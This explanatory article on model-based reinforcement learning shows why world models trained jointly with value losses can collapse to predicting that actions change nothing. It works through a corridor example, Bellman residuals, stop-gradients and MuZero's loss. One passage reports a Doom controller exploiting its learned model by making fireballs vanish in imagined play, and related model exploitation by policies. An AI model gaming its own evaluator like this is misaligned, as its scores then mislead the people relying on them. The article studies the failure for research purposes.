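# Why world models trained together with policies can collapse to predicting that nothing changes

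## What are a world model, a policy and a value target, and how are they trained together?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided only by numerical rewards. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a world model, which is a function that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. The agent can then use the predictions to plan, or practise on them instead of in the real environment. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) surveys such models in robotics, driving, games, video generation and medical imaging.

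Training itself can introduce errors into a world model. If the agent's estimates of future reward are also used to adjust the model, the easiest adjustment can be to make it predict that actions change nothing. This possibility follows from the training rules, but it is less clear whether it happens in trained agents. Researchers have measured several related failures, but no one seems to have named and measured exactly this one in a paper.

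### A corridor of four cells

Take a corridor with cells A, B, C and G, in that order. The agent has two actions: *wait*, which leaves it where it is, and *step*, which moves it one cell towards G. Entering G earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Everything else earns 0. The cell that the agent occupies is the state. (The corridor is a cut-down cousin of a five-cell grid in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long technical overview of the field.)

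A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. In this example, the policy is "always step". The discount factor, written γ, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ to the power k. The value of a state is the expected sum of discounted future rewards when the agent starts there and follows the policy. With γ = 0.9, C has value 1, B has 0.9 and A has 0.81. G has value 0 because nothing follows it.

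Nobody has to add up the whole future to get these numbers. Each value follows from the next one by the Bellman equation:

V(s) = r + γV(s′)

Here r is the reward for the move and s′ is the next state. When chance plays a part, the right-hand side is an average. For B, the equation gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, as it should.

Learning algorithms use the equation to correct value estimates. Suppose the agent correctly estimates the value of C as 1 but underestimates the value of B as 0.5. It steps from B to C and computes r + γV(C) = 0.9. This is the value target, which the estimate for B should match. The difference between the estimate and the target, 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, is the Bellman residual. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent closes a tenth of the gap and raises its estimate for B to 0.54. Because the target depends on the estimate for C, an error in that estimate would have carried over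 to B.

To choose between actions, the agent needs a value for each one, which is the return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. In B, stepping is worth 0.9. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the agent is still in B one step later. The action gap is therefore 0.09. Both actions earn an immediate reward of 0, so the gap exists only because they lead to different cells.

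The transition model, or dynamics, is the function that gives the next cell. A world model is a learned transition model, usually paired with a reward predictor. If the agent sees camera images instead of the cell's letter, it also needs an encoder, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers called the latent state. The transition model then predicts the next latent state from the current one. The model can feed its own predictions back in to produce an imagined rollout, a sequence of states and rewards generated without using the environment. From A, under "always step", a correct model generates B, C, G with rewards 0, 0, 1.

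Zidan and colleagues list three properties that distinguish a world model from other predictors. The first is that it predicts how the environment changes in response to specific actions. A model that has collapsed in the sense above has lost this property, though it may still produce smooth and plausible rollouts.

### Which update changes which part

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea of training a policy on a model's predictions to two 1990 papers that do not cite each other. Richard Sutton, who started from dynamic programming, wanted a single control loop that learns from both real and simulated experience. Jürgen Schmidhuber was working with recurrent neural networks and wanted a differentiable model of the environment, so that he could propagate errors in the outcome back to the actions that caused them. Training a policy this way can also change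 the model's weights, unless the designer prevents it.

Sutton's architecture is called Dyna. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that the name now covers any method that uses a learned model to generate synthetic data for an ordinary learner. In the simplest version, the agent acts, observes the next state and the reward, and updates its action values from that real transition. It then records the transition in a table, which is the model. Finally, it samples some state-action pairs it has already tried, looks up their outcomes in the table, and applies the same update to these imagined transitions.

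In the corridor example, all action values start at 0, the learning rate is 1, and the agent walks once from A to G. Only the last move gives a reward, so only the value of stepping from C changes, rising to 1. The model now stores all three transitions. If the next imagined updates start from B and then A, the value of stepping from B rises to 0.9 and the value of stepping from A rises to 0.81. Without the model, the agent would have to walk the corridor twice more to learn these values.

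The table changes only when the agent copies in what it observed. The imagined updates read the table but change only the values, so even very bad values cannot alter the entry for stepping from B. *Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online* (2024) describes the agent and the world model in Dyna as learning alongside each other, but "in a decoupled manner".

Larger problems need a neural network in place of the table. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing faulty world models, describes the usual training method, maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model's parameters to make the observed transitions as probable as possible. The loss for each transition is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next state. Suppose the agent steps from B to C. The loss is 0.01 if the model gave C a probability of 0.99, but 4.6 if it gave 0.99 to staying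 in B and 0.01 to C. This is a grounding loss, one that ties predictions to what the environment did, so predicting "nothing changes" produces a high loss wherever the data show change.

So why would anyone let value errors into the model? Because likelihood training has a weakness of its own. It rewards accurate prediction, whereas the agent needs reward, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* warns that the discrepancy can produce poor policies. *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example: a model with limited capacity, trained on images, may spend that capacity on the background, which fills most of the pixels, and neglect the small moving object that matters for control. One remedy is to train the model and the policy jointly, for what the model's predictions do to the values. In the overview's formulation, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts parameters to reduce a loss) chooses the model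 that minimises the average of

(R(s, a) + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))², where s′ = M(s, a)

Q is the action value, R is the reward and M is the learned transition model. V comes from planning through M. The squared term uses the next state that M predicts rather than the one the environment produced, which is recorded in the data.

| Training | What the error compares | What the error changes | What it leaves alone |
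|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna, imagined updates | A value and a target computed from the model's output | Values, and through them the policy | The model |
| Maximum likelihood | The predicted and the observed next state | The model | Values and policy |
| Joint, with the policy held fixed | A value and a target computed through the model | Values and the model | The policy |

Many working systems combine the last two rows. TD-MPC2, a planning agent that the overview describes, adjusts all its parameters to reduce the sum of a latent-state error, a reward error and a value error. Value errors therefore affect its dynamics model, but the latent-state error also ties each predicted latent state to the encoding of the observation that actually came next.

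### Stop-gradients and target networks

Whether a value error changes the world model depends on which parts of the calculation the gradient passes through. Neural networks learn by following a gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little. The optimiser could shrink the residual of −0.4 in B by raising the value of B, by lowering the value of C, or by changing the prediction that stepping leads to C. Only raising the value of B corrects the error, because the value of C and the prediction were already right.

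A stop-gradient treats a quantity as a constant when computing the update. The quantity stays in the loss, but no gradient flows through it. A stop-gradient around the whole target therefore leaves only the first route open. Standard value learning works this way, and the overview calls the result a semi-gradient because the update follows only half of the dependence. The Dreamer agents, which train their policies inside a latent world model, also put a stop-gradient around the target when they train the value function. This prevents the value loss from changing the rollout through the target. But the value function also takes a latent state as input, so keeping value errors from changing the encoder requires blocking the gradient there too.

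Remove the stop-gradient and the third route opens. Write e for the residual V(s) − [r + γV(s′)], and θ for the model's parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient of e² with respect to θ, counting only the path through the predicted next state, is

−2γe · V′(s′) · ∂s′/∂θ

where V′(s′) is the slope of the value function at the predicted state. In B the residual is negative, so the optimiser moves the prediction towards states of lower value. In the corridor that means away from C and back towards B.

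If the network that produces the targets changes with every update, the targets shift while the learner is being trained to match them. Designers therefore compute targets with a target network, a second copy that lags behind the first. Some freeze the copy and refresh it periodically. Others move it a small fraction of the way toward the current network at each update. With a fraction of 0.01, the copy takes about 69 updates to cover half the distance to a network that has stopped changing. Encoders can also have lagging copies, which helps to prevent representation collapse, where different observations all map to nearly the same latent state.

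A target network alone does not protect the dynamics model, as the formula above shows. Freezing V fixes the values of B and C, but V still has a slope with respect to its input, the predicted next state. The gradient therefore passes through V and into the model unless a stop-gradient is applied to the prediction as well.

### Exploiting a model and corrupting it

Even if the designer closes every such path, so that only real transitions change the model, the model will still contain mistakes. Suppose it wrongly predicts that waiting in A leads straight to G with a reward of 1. In imagined rollouts, waiting in A is then worth 1, compared with 0.81 for stepping. A policy trained on these rollouts will learn to wait, and in the real corridor it will wait forever and receive no reward.

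This is model exploitation, in which a policy gains predicted return from a model's errors rather than from better behaviour. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes it as optimisation over actions that finds where the model is "erroneously optimistic". It gets worse because training queries the model at the states the new policy visits, which may be far from the states where data was collected, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines exploitation as a disagreement between two transition models about which of two policies is better. It finds the verb "exploit" used in this sense as early as 1996. The term "model exploitation" became common only after two papers from 2018 and 2019.

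The best-known case comes from the first of those papers, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent for a task in the video game Doom, where it has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as a solution. They trained the parts separately. An encoder learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, learned from the recorded play of a random policy to predict the next latent state and whether the agent would die. Then a controller with only 1,088 parameters learned entirely inside the game that the network generated. An evolutionary search kept the controllers that survived longest there, but it could not alter the network.

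A temperature setting controlled how random the generated game was. At 0.10, which left almost no randomness, the controller survived an average of 2,086 steps in the generated game, nearly a perfect score. In the real game it survived 193, no better than the 210 of a policy that acts at random. The monsters in the generated game had never fired, because although the network represented several possible futures at each step, sampling at such a low temperature never selected those in which a fireball forms.

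Ha and Schmidhuber report that the monsters didn't shoot whatever the agent did, so the controller didn't have to exploit the model to get that score. In their early experiments, it did learn to exploit the model, by moving in a way that kept the monsters from shooting during some rollouts and made fireballs vanish as they began to form. They discuss both under the heading "Cheating the World Model". To reduce the problem, they made the generated game noisier. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored 918 in the generated game and 1,092 in the real one.

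Newer agents do not always show the problem. *Dream-MPC* (2026) presents a planner that optimises its actions inside a latent model. The paper compares predicted and actual returns on one simulated task, swinging up a jointed pendulum, and reports small differences over three training runs with ten test episodes each. It says this is probably because the prediction horizon is short and the planner replans at every step, and notes that models for other environments may be less accurate.

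In all of this the model is fixed. Its errors come from too little data, limited capacity or careless sampling, and training moves the policy towards them. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the standard arrangement as a game in which one player picks the policy that earns the most reward in the model, and the other picks the model that best predicts what happens when that policy runs in the real environment. If both choices are close to the best available, the policy is close to optimal in the real environment, within a bound that depends on how far each choice falls short and how badly the model mispredicts which states the best policy would visit. This guarantee requires the model to be chosen for how well it predicts the real environment.

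Joint training without grounding breaks that condition. Even if the policy stays fixed, the optimiser changes the model in whatever way makes the values look consistent. Exploitation requires errors that make the policy look better than it is, whereas corruption requires only errors that shrink the residual, which may raise, lower or not change the imagined return. Corruption can also start from an accurate model.

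This is what the corridor's transition table looks like before and after a complete collapse:

| State | Action | Next state, correct model | Next state, collapsed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wait | A | A |
| A | step | B | A |
| B | wait | B | B |
| B | step | C | B |
| C | wait | C | C |
| C | step | G | C |

Half of the collapsed entries are correct, because waiting changes nothing. Every entry is a self-transition, one whose next state is the current state. The collapse is also a case of no-op copying, in which the model predicts for *step* the outcome of *wait*, the no-op action. The two descriptions are equivalent in the corridor but differ when the world moves by itself. On a conveyor belt that carries the agent one cell per tick, a no-op copier would correctly predict the belt's motion and miss only the effect of the agent's own step.

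If the values stay correct but the table collapses, the model predicts that stepping from B leads to B. The predicted worth of stepping is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the same as waiting. The action gap of 0.09 disappears, so a planner in B has no reason to prefer either action. However, a model can be wrong about states and still right about their values, which the literature calls value equivalence, so an error in the table may not show up in the loss used to train it.

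## How can a fixed policy push the error into the model?

The optimiser can remove a Bellman residual by changing the policy, and with it the value of the state, by changing the predicted reward, or by changing the transition model so that the action appears to lead somewhere else. Any of these changes can bring the loss to zero, whether or not it corrects the real error. If a designer freezes some of these parts, the optimiser therefore makes the whole correction in the parts that can still change.

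### Waiting and going

An agent in state s has two actions, both with a reward of 0. *Wait* leaves it in s, and *Go* takes it to state G. Unlike the corridor's G, this one has value because the rewards come after arrival, so V(G) = 1. The discount factor is 0.99. The policy always waits, so it never receives any reward from s, and V(s) = 0 is correct for this policy.

Now train the model on an imagined *go*, with the policy and V frozen, to minimise

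(r + 0.99·V(next) − V(s))²

If the model predicts the true successor, G, the loss is (0.99 − 0)², or about 0.98. If it predicts s, the loss is 0. The optimiser therefore moves the prediction from G, which was correct, to s, which is wrong, and the model then predicts the same outcome for *go* as for *wait*.

The residual of 0.99 has three possible repairs:

| What can change | The change that removes the residual | Is it true of the environment? |
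|---|---|---|
| Policy and its value | The policy switches to *go* and V(s) rises to 0.99 | Yes |
| Reward model | The predicted reward for *go* falls to −0.99 | No |
| Transition model | *Go* leads to s | No |

If V(s) rose while the policy kept waiting, the agent's real experience in s, which still gives no reward, would pull the value back to 0. The reward model usually has its own loss, which ties it to observed rewards. The remaining way to reduce the error is to change the transition model. Errors can also start in the reward model. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) describes how a bad reward model can damage the dynamics when the same consistency update changes both, and how the damaged dynamics can then spoil the values.

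If the policy had switched to *go*, V(s) would be 0.99, and the loss for the true transition would be (0.99 × 1 − 0.99)² = 0. The environment, the action and the formula are the same, but the loss is different because it subtracts V(s), which depends on the policy.

All of this is calculated from the loss, not observed in an experiment, and it leaves out two things a real agent would have: a grounding loss and a larger world. A grounding loss would penalise the false prediction wherever the agent had actually tried *go*. In a larger world, s might not be the only state with value 0, and any next state with that value would fit equally well. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for reaching goals from a fixed dataset, describes such interchangeable states as a level set of the value function, like the points at one height on a map. The value loss therefore explains why the prediction leaves G but not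 why it should land on s instead of another state with value 0, so a collapse to "nothing changes" needs something else that favours s.

A loss of 0 also doesn't show that the model is accurate. *Valdi* (2026), which tests an agent with a diffusion model for its dynamics, measures the two separately. A small residual along an imagined rollout shows that the value function is consistent from one step to the next. The paper uses the term "grounding" for how closely the imagined states resemble the ones the agent will meet.

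### The residual was an advantage

It is tempting to call the 0.99 an error, but every number in it was correct. The advantage of an action is its action value minus the value of the state:

A(s, a) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

With the true reward and the true next state, this equals the residual inside the loss. *Go* has an advantage of 0.99 because going is better than what the policy does now. A policy's Bellman equation holds on average over the actions the policy takes, but not for each action separately unless all the actions are equally good.

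Suppose a designer requires it anyway, and the optimiser succeeds for every action in every state. Then r + γV(s′) = V(s) in the fitted model whatever the agent does, so every action has value V(s). V therefore also satisfies the equation for an optimal value function, which takes the maximum over actions instead of the policy's choice. Every policy looks optimal in this model, so a planner can't use it to find an improvement on the current one. If the optimiser only partly succeeds, the advantages shrink but don't disappear.

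One such model always exists. It ignores the action and predicts the mixture of rewards and next states that the policy produces on average. That mixture has the value V(s) by definition, so the residual is 0 everywhere. In the waiting example, the mixture is "stay in s".

Bad actions lose their disadvantages too. In the corridor, where the policy always steps, waiting in B has an advantage of −0.09. Predicting the true outcome of *wait*, which is B, gives a loss of 0.0081, while predicting C gives a loss of zero. Training would therefore push the model to predict that waiting moves the agent forward, which is the opposite of predicting that nothing changes. In general, the model copies the outcome of the policy's own behaviour to other actions, and this leads it to predict that nothing changes only if the policy mostly does nothing. An agent early in training, or one that has learned that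 moving is dangerous, might have such a policy. For an agent that is always moving, something else would have to make the loss favour self-transitions.

A milder version of this problem appears in the theory of value equivalence. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) studies models that give the correct values for a chosen set of policies. Matching the values of all deterministic policies is enough for optimal planning. But if the set leaves out even one, the model may give the wrong value for it, and if that policy is the only optimal one, planning with the model can return a worse policy. In the example, the missing policy is "always go". By the paper's argument, a model that matches only "always wait" can be wrong about *go*. Imposing the waiting policy's value on every action is worse, because it gives the wrong prediction the lowest loss.

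*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) provides experimental evidence for the milder problem. MuZero is an agent that plays board and video games by searching through a learned model. It trains this model to predict rewards, values and policies, without any loss that compares the predicted latent state with the real one. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of two small control tasks, Cart Pole and a deterministic Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They took a policy, computed the discounted reward that it would collect over a limited number of steps in the real environment, and compared this with the model's prediction.

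The error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, which limited how far planning could improve on what the agent already did. MuZero's search partly avoids the problem because the policy network guides it towards actions that the model tends to predict better. These results don't demonstrate erased advantages, because MuZero unrolls its model along actions that the agent took, with real rewards in the targets, and so never fits an untried action to the value of the current policy. A lack of relevant data is enough to explain why the model is unreliable about unfamiliar behaviour.

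### Lagging policies and values

The problem persists after a better action becomes available because policies improve in small steps and value estimates lag behind them.

Once the model has collapsed, *go* is worth 0.99 × V(s) = 0 in it, the same as *wait*, so planning gives the agent no reason to try *go*. It would have to do so for some other reason, such as random exploration. The data it gathers while waiting can't correct the model, because the agent would record the same transitions if *go* really did nothing. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind, that watching an agent act for any number of episodes may not reveal how much of its lost return comes from how it chooses actions and how much from its model. The paper notes that the model may be exact on everything the agent does, with all the ambiguity coming from actions it has never tried.

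Suppose the agent does stumble on G, switches its policy to *go*, and learns from real experience that V(s) = 0.99. The true transition now costs 0. The false self-transition costs

(0.99 × 0.99 − 0.99)² = (−0.0099)² ≈ 0.0001

The loss is now lower for the correct prediction than for the error, but the difference is ten thousand times smaller than it was when the error had the lower loss. Let p be the probability that the model gives to G after *go*, with the rest on s, and apply plain gradient descent to p with a learning rate of 0.1. While V(s) = 0, p halves about every three updates. Once V(s) = 0.99, the model needs about 35,000 updates to close half of the gap between p and 1. It would recover faster with an optimiser that rescales small gradients, such as Adam, at least if no larger gradients reach the same parameters. A grounding loss would be a much better remedy, since it doesn't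 depend on the values.

A delay in updating the values is enough to start the collapse. Suppose the model is correct, the policy switches to *go* at once, and the main value network immediately learns V(s) = 0.99. The loss, however, takes all its values from a target network that starts with V(s) = 0 and moves 1% of the way to the main network at each update. When the target network's V(s) has reached 0.9, the loss is still 0.0081 for the true successor and 0.00008 for the false one. The two losses become equal only at V(s) = 0.980, after about 460 updates. With the same learning rate as before, p drops below 5% within the first 20 updates. The optimiser would therefore have several hundred updates in which to corrupt the model. This is also a toy calculation, and it assumes that nothing else keeps the model correct.

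In real agents, the policy that acts can differ from the policy that the values describe. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes agents that act by planning but train their value function on the actions of a separate policy that doesn't search. The paper argues that errors from this mismatch compound, because each Bellman update builds on the previous update's mistakes. It discusses the value estimate, not the dynamics. Still, if the planner chooses better actions than the policy being evaluated, those actions have positive advantages, and a loss that forced every action to match the evaluated policy's value would erase those advantages from the model. This last point is an inference from the algebra above, not a finding of the paper.

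He and colleagues found this gap in MuZero, whose agents scored substantially higher throughout training when they used search than when they sampled actions directly from the policy network. But MuZero takes its value targets from the search, so they reflect the stronger behaviour. It also reruns the search on old trajectories with the latest network, which keeps the targets up to date.

*VPFlow* comes closer to the schedule in the example. It alternates between training the value function, latent dynamics and encoder together and training the policy. However, each goal gives a reward only when the agent reaches it, so the method can compute the returns directly and use them as fixed targets. It doesn't have to train one value estimate to match another, so a lagging value doesn't feed back into its own target. Freezing the policy while the model trains is therefore not enough to produce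 the failure, which also depends on what the value loss compares and for which actions.

### Averaging over the policy's own actions

The pressure on *go* came from applying the waiting policy's equation to an action that the policy never takes. Written out in full, the equation is an average:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [r(s, a) + γV(s′ₐ)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in s, and s′ₐ is the state that follows. If the loss computes this average first and then squares its difference from V(s), the prediction for *go* has a weight of zero, so it receives no gradient and stays correct if it was already correct.

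Averaging also leaves the accurate model with no residual when the policy mixes its actions. Suppose the agent goes 10% of the time and waits otherwise. Then V(s) is 0.908, and the advantage is 0.0817 for going and −0.0091 for waiting. Weighted by how often the policy takes each action, the advantages cancel: 0.1 × 0.0817 − 0.9 × 0.0091 ≈ 0.

The order of squaring and averaging matters, and it is easy to get wrong in code. If a program samples one action from the policy, squares its residual, and averages over many samples, the accurate model has a loss of about 0.0007. The optimiser can reduce that to 0 by making both actions lead to G with a probability of 10%, which is the action-blind mixture again. The pressure towards this mixture is far weaker than before, but still present. A stop-gradient around the whole target would remove it, because each update would then be proportional to the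 residual, and the residuals cancel on average.

Importance weighting has the same effect when the imagined actions come from a source other than the policy. Suppose a coin flip chooses between *wait* and *go*, each with probability 0.5. Importance weighting multiplies each residual by the policy's probability of that action divided by the coin's. For a policy that always waits, the weight of *go* is 0 / 0.5 = 0, and the weight of *wait* is 1 / 0.5 = 2. The weighted average is the same as the average residual the policy's own actions would have produced.

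Farquhar and colleagues follow this practice in their self-consistency experiments. By default they sample imagined actions from the agent's own policy. When they use another source, they correct the targets with V-Trace, a form of importance weighting that caps large weights. Their losses therefore don't match the simplest form of the wait/go example, in which the policy's value is imposed on an action the policy never takes.

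Another option is to compare the target with the action value Q(s, *go*) instead of V(s), as in the joint loss from the technical overview. This protects the model only where the action values are already accurate. If the agent has tried *go* and learned that it is worth 0.99, predicting the true successor adds no loss. But if it has never tried *go* and the estimate is still at its initial value of 0, the loss is the same as at the start and the model collapses in the same way.

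Averaging also leaves the model's predictions unconstrained for actions the policy neglects, and even for actions the policy takes, the model's errors can cancel in the average. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, one action always leads to a reward c and the other never does, but the learned model swaps them. If the policy picks each action half the time, the true and predicted returns are both c/2, so a loss on the average value is zero. But if a parameter θ raises the probability of the good action, the true return rises with θ at a rate of c/4 at that point, while the predicted return falls at the same rate. Training the policy on the model would therefore make the good action less likely.

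*VIPO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a value loss to train a model on a fixed dataset. It estimates the value of the policy that collected the data, directly from the data, and penalises the model if its predictions imply a different value. That policy never changes, but the loss averages over its actions, and a likelihood loss also trains the model to predict the recorded transitions. Chen and colleagues report that the value loss made the model more accurate.

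### When the policy and the model share parameters

A policy that cannot affect the outcome is effectively fixed, even if the designer did not intend to freeze it. In an appendix to *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit, a task with a single decision. Theirs has only one action, so the policy has nothing to choose. The true reward is 1/2, and the model predicts 1/2 + θ, where θ is a parameter shared by the policy and the model. The model is correct at θ = 0. Changing θ cannot alter the true return, but the derivative of the model's return with respect to θ is 1. "This derivative changes the model, not the policy", they write. One step that raises θ to 0.1 increases the predicted return to 0.6 and leaves the true return at 0.5.

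With shared parameters, the derivative of the predicted return has two parts. One passes through the policy and measures how much better the agent would do in the model if it acted differently. The other passes through the model and measures how much higher the prediction would be if the model were different. Automatic differentiation adds the two unless the designer separates them. The policy's part is zero in the bandit because there is only one action. In any other task, freezing the policy during the update also makes this part zero, so the remaining derivative changes only the model.

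Zhu and colleagues use the bandit to show where their theorem stops applying. The theorem bounds the difference between the policy gradient computed in the model and the true one, but only while the model stays frozen during differentiation. It does not cover unrestricted training of shared parameters, which they write would require a method to separate the two derivative paths or prove an additional bound. They add that the premises must be checked again when an encoder is updated, which matters because many agents feed one encoder's output to both the policy and the dynamics.

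The bandit is limited evidence for the collapse. It is a theoretical counterexample without a training experiment. Its optimiser tries to raise a return, whereas the waiting agent's optimiser tries to shrink a residual, and it corrupts a reward rather than a transition. It does show that a gradient can be large and correctly computed yet contain no information about how to act.

### Has anyone observed no-op copying?

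No published experiment appears to show a value loss turning the predicted outcome of an action into the outcome of doing nothing. Researchers have observed models whose predictions depend too little on the action, but the cause was something other than a value loss.

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) studies world models trained on the recorded behaviour of an expert. The expert nearly always does the same thing in a given situation, so a model can predict the recorded next state without using the action. The paper writes out the solution such a model may learn, which is to predict the average outcome of the expert's behaviour whatever action it receives. This is the same action-blind mixture that satisfies the value loss above, but here it comes from the data alone. If the recorded policy mostly waits, this solution predicts that nothing changes.

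In one test, Nam and colleagues used Push-T, a task in which the agent has to push a block to a target position. They trained a model on recordings of an expert that moves towards the block when far from it. When they changed the actions supplied to the model, its predictions changed less in regions where the expert's behaviour was one-sided. The model then did poorly on Avoid-T, which needs only familiar movements but requires the agent to stay away from the block. Other models in the study received the objects' true positions instead of images, and their predictions and plans also got worse when the goal changed, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation.

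Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, measured more directly how a model's predictions respond to actions. They took published checkpoints of the planning agent TD-MPC2, froze everything except the dynamics, and retrained the dynamics on 100,000 interactions chosen in different ways. Then they changed an action slightly in a simulator and compared the change in the true outcome over five steps with the change in the model's prediction. Their score is the size of the difference between the two changes divided by the size of the true change, so a model that ignored the action would score 1.

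A dynamics model trained on expert recordings predicted states about as well as one trained on similar recordings with random noise added to the actions. But training on the noisy recordings made predictions of a nudge's effect about 16% more accurate in a cube-pushing task and about 48% more accurate in a peg-insertion task. Most of that difference would not have shown up in an ordinary measure of prediction error.

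Gaggar and colleagues retrained the dynamics only to match the encoding of the next observation, with no value error in the loss, so value pressure during that training can't explain the weak response. More varied data fixes a model that never had to use the action, but it might not fix a model under value pressure, which could start out accurate and stop predicting the effect of *go* correctly after updates on imagined transitions. To test this directly, researchers would have to freeze a policy that mostly waits, train an accurate model on the value loss for every action, and measure whether its predictions for the other actions drift towards the outcome of waiting. Running the same updates without the value loss would show how much of the drift that loss caused.

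## Why does predicting no change cost so little?

Many agents apply value losses only to transitions they have recorded. For a deterministic step, such a loss is lowest when the prediction is right, so unlike the loss in the wait/go example, it doesn't push an accurate model towards a false one. But it barely rises when the prediction is wrong. Predicting no change is one of the mistakes that raise it least, because a state usually has almost the same value as the next one.

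### Models that only have to get the values right

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski proposed value-aware model learning in 2017, to stop models from wasting capacity on details that don't affect decisions. As *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, their loss checks whether the model and the environment give the next state the same expected value. Nobody knows the right value function in advance, so they take a set of candidate functions and minimise the error for whichever candidate makes it largest. Farahmand's 2018 version uses the agent's current value estimate instead. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, write the newer loss, for one step, as

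(E[V(ŝ′)] − E[V(s′)])²

where ŝ′ is the model's next state and s′ the environment's. This is a value-matching loss, because it compares the values of the two states and never the states themselves.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a definition in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A Bellman update takes a function v that assigns a number to every state and replaces v(s) with the average of r + γv(s′) under some policy. For a chosen set of policies and set of functions, two models are value equivalent if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

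Many false models qualify because each function they must match removes only some of the free numbers in the model. With five states and two actions, a transition table has 50 entries, of which 40 are free, because the probabilities for each state and action must add up to 1. Matching one function under one policy adds five equations, one per state, and leaves up to 35 free numbers. Adding a second policy that takes the other action in every state lowers this to 30. With both policies, four suitable functions leave no free numbers. Grimm and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind, in which each new function removes more free numbers when the set contains more independent policies. If the sets include every policy and every function, only the true model remains. A constant function, which gives all states the same number, removes no free numbers, because every model predicts it correctly.

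Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of their models and compared value-equivalent training with maximum likelihood on two small grid tasks and a pole-balancing task. Planning with the value-equivalent models gave better policies, especially when capacity was small.

*Proper Value Equivalence* restricts the functions to the true value functions of policies, and finds that inaccurate models can still qualify even when the set contains every policy. It gives an example in Four Rooms, a grid world divided by walls. The model's trajectories cut diagonally across the grid, which the real environment doesn't allow, yet every policy has the right value. The theory also lets a model give any dynamics to features that never affect value, so a model of a racing game could freeze the clouds and still give every policy the right value. Predicting no change is therefore sometimes what a designer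 wants, and it does harm only when the frozen part of the state matters to some policy that the agent might need.

### What MuZero's loss leaves free

MuZero is the best-known agent trained in this way. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three connected networks. The first encodes recent observations as a latent state. The second takes a latent state and an action and outputs a reward and the next latent state. The third reads a policy and a value off any latent state. To train them, MuZero takes a recorded trajectory, encodes its first state, and feeds in the recorded actions one at a time for K = 5 steps. The loss is

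Σₖ [ℓ(reward) + ℓ(value) + ℓ(policy)] + c‖θ‖²

where k runs from 0 to K and each ℓ measures the error of one prediction at step k. The reward target is the observed reward. The policy target is the distribution of actions that the tree search chose at that point. In Atari games, the value target adds up ten steps of discounted reward and then the search's own value estimate. The last term penalises large parameters.

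*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the transition has no explicit target. If the second network returned its input unchanged, the model would predict the same value and policy at all five steps, and the loss would rise only to the extent that the targets changed along the real trajectory.

Grimm and colleagues point out that these targets make MuZero's model match more than a single value function, since they include a distribution over value bins and a probability for each action. They suggest that this may explain MuZero's strong results. *Proper Value Equivalence* proves only that minimising a simplified version of the loss bounds the value error of the policy that collects the data, whereas optimal planning requires such a bound for every deterministic policy. The paper therefore tries storing past policies with their value functions and adding a value loss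 for each, which slightly raised MuZero's median score across 57 Atari games.

### What a self-transition costs on real data

Suppose the agent follows its policy for one deterministic step, from s to s′, and receives the reward r. The Bellman equation V(s) = r + γV(s′) gives V(s′) = (V(s) − r)/γ. A model that predicts a self-transition has the value V(s) where it should have V(s′), so it is off by

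V(s′) − V(s) = ((1 − γ)V(s) − r)/γ

When the reward is zero, predicting no change gives an error of (1 − γ)/γ times the state's value, V(s). The value should grow by a factor of 1/γ because a future reward is one step closer, and the self-transition leaves out only that growth. The error is 11% of V(s) at γ = 0.9, 1% at 0.99 and 0.3% at 0.997, the discount that MuZero uses in Atari. The squared errors are about 0.012, 0.0001 and 0.000009 times V(s)². An agent that acts twice as often needs a discount closer to 1 to look equally far ahead in time, which roughly halves the error and quarters the squared loss.

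Unrolling the model for several steps helps only a little. If the latent state stayed frozen for all five of MuZero's steps, the predicted value would be 1.5% off at the fifth step, and the five squared errors would add up to about 55 times the one-step loss. This total is still only 0.0005 times the square of V(s).

For Atari, MuZero uses a cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. It compresses each value, roughly by taking a square root, and represents the result as weights on 601 bins, one for each whole number from −300 to 300. A value of 100 becomes 9.15, which puts a weight of 0.85 on bin 9 and 0.15 on bin 10. After one step without reward, the value should be 100.3, which moves about 0.015 of the weight from bin 9 to bin 10. A model that predicts no change misses this shift, which adds about 0.0009 to the loss.

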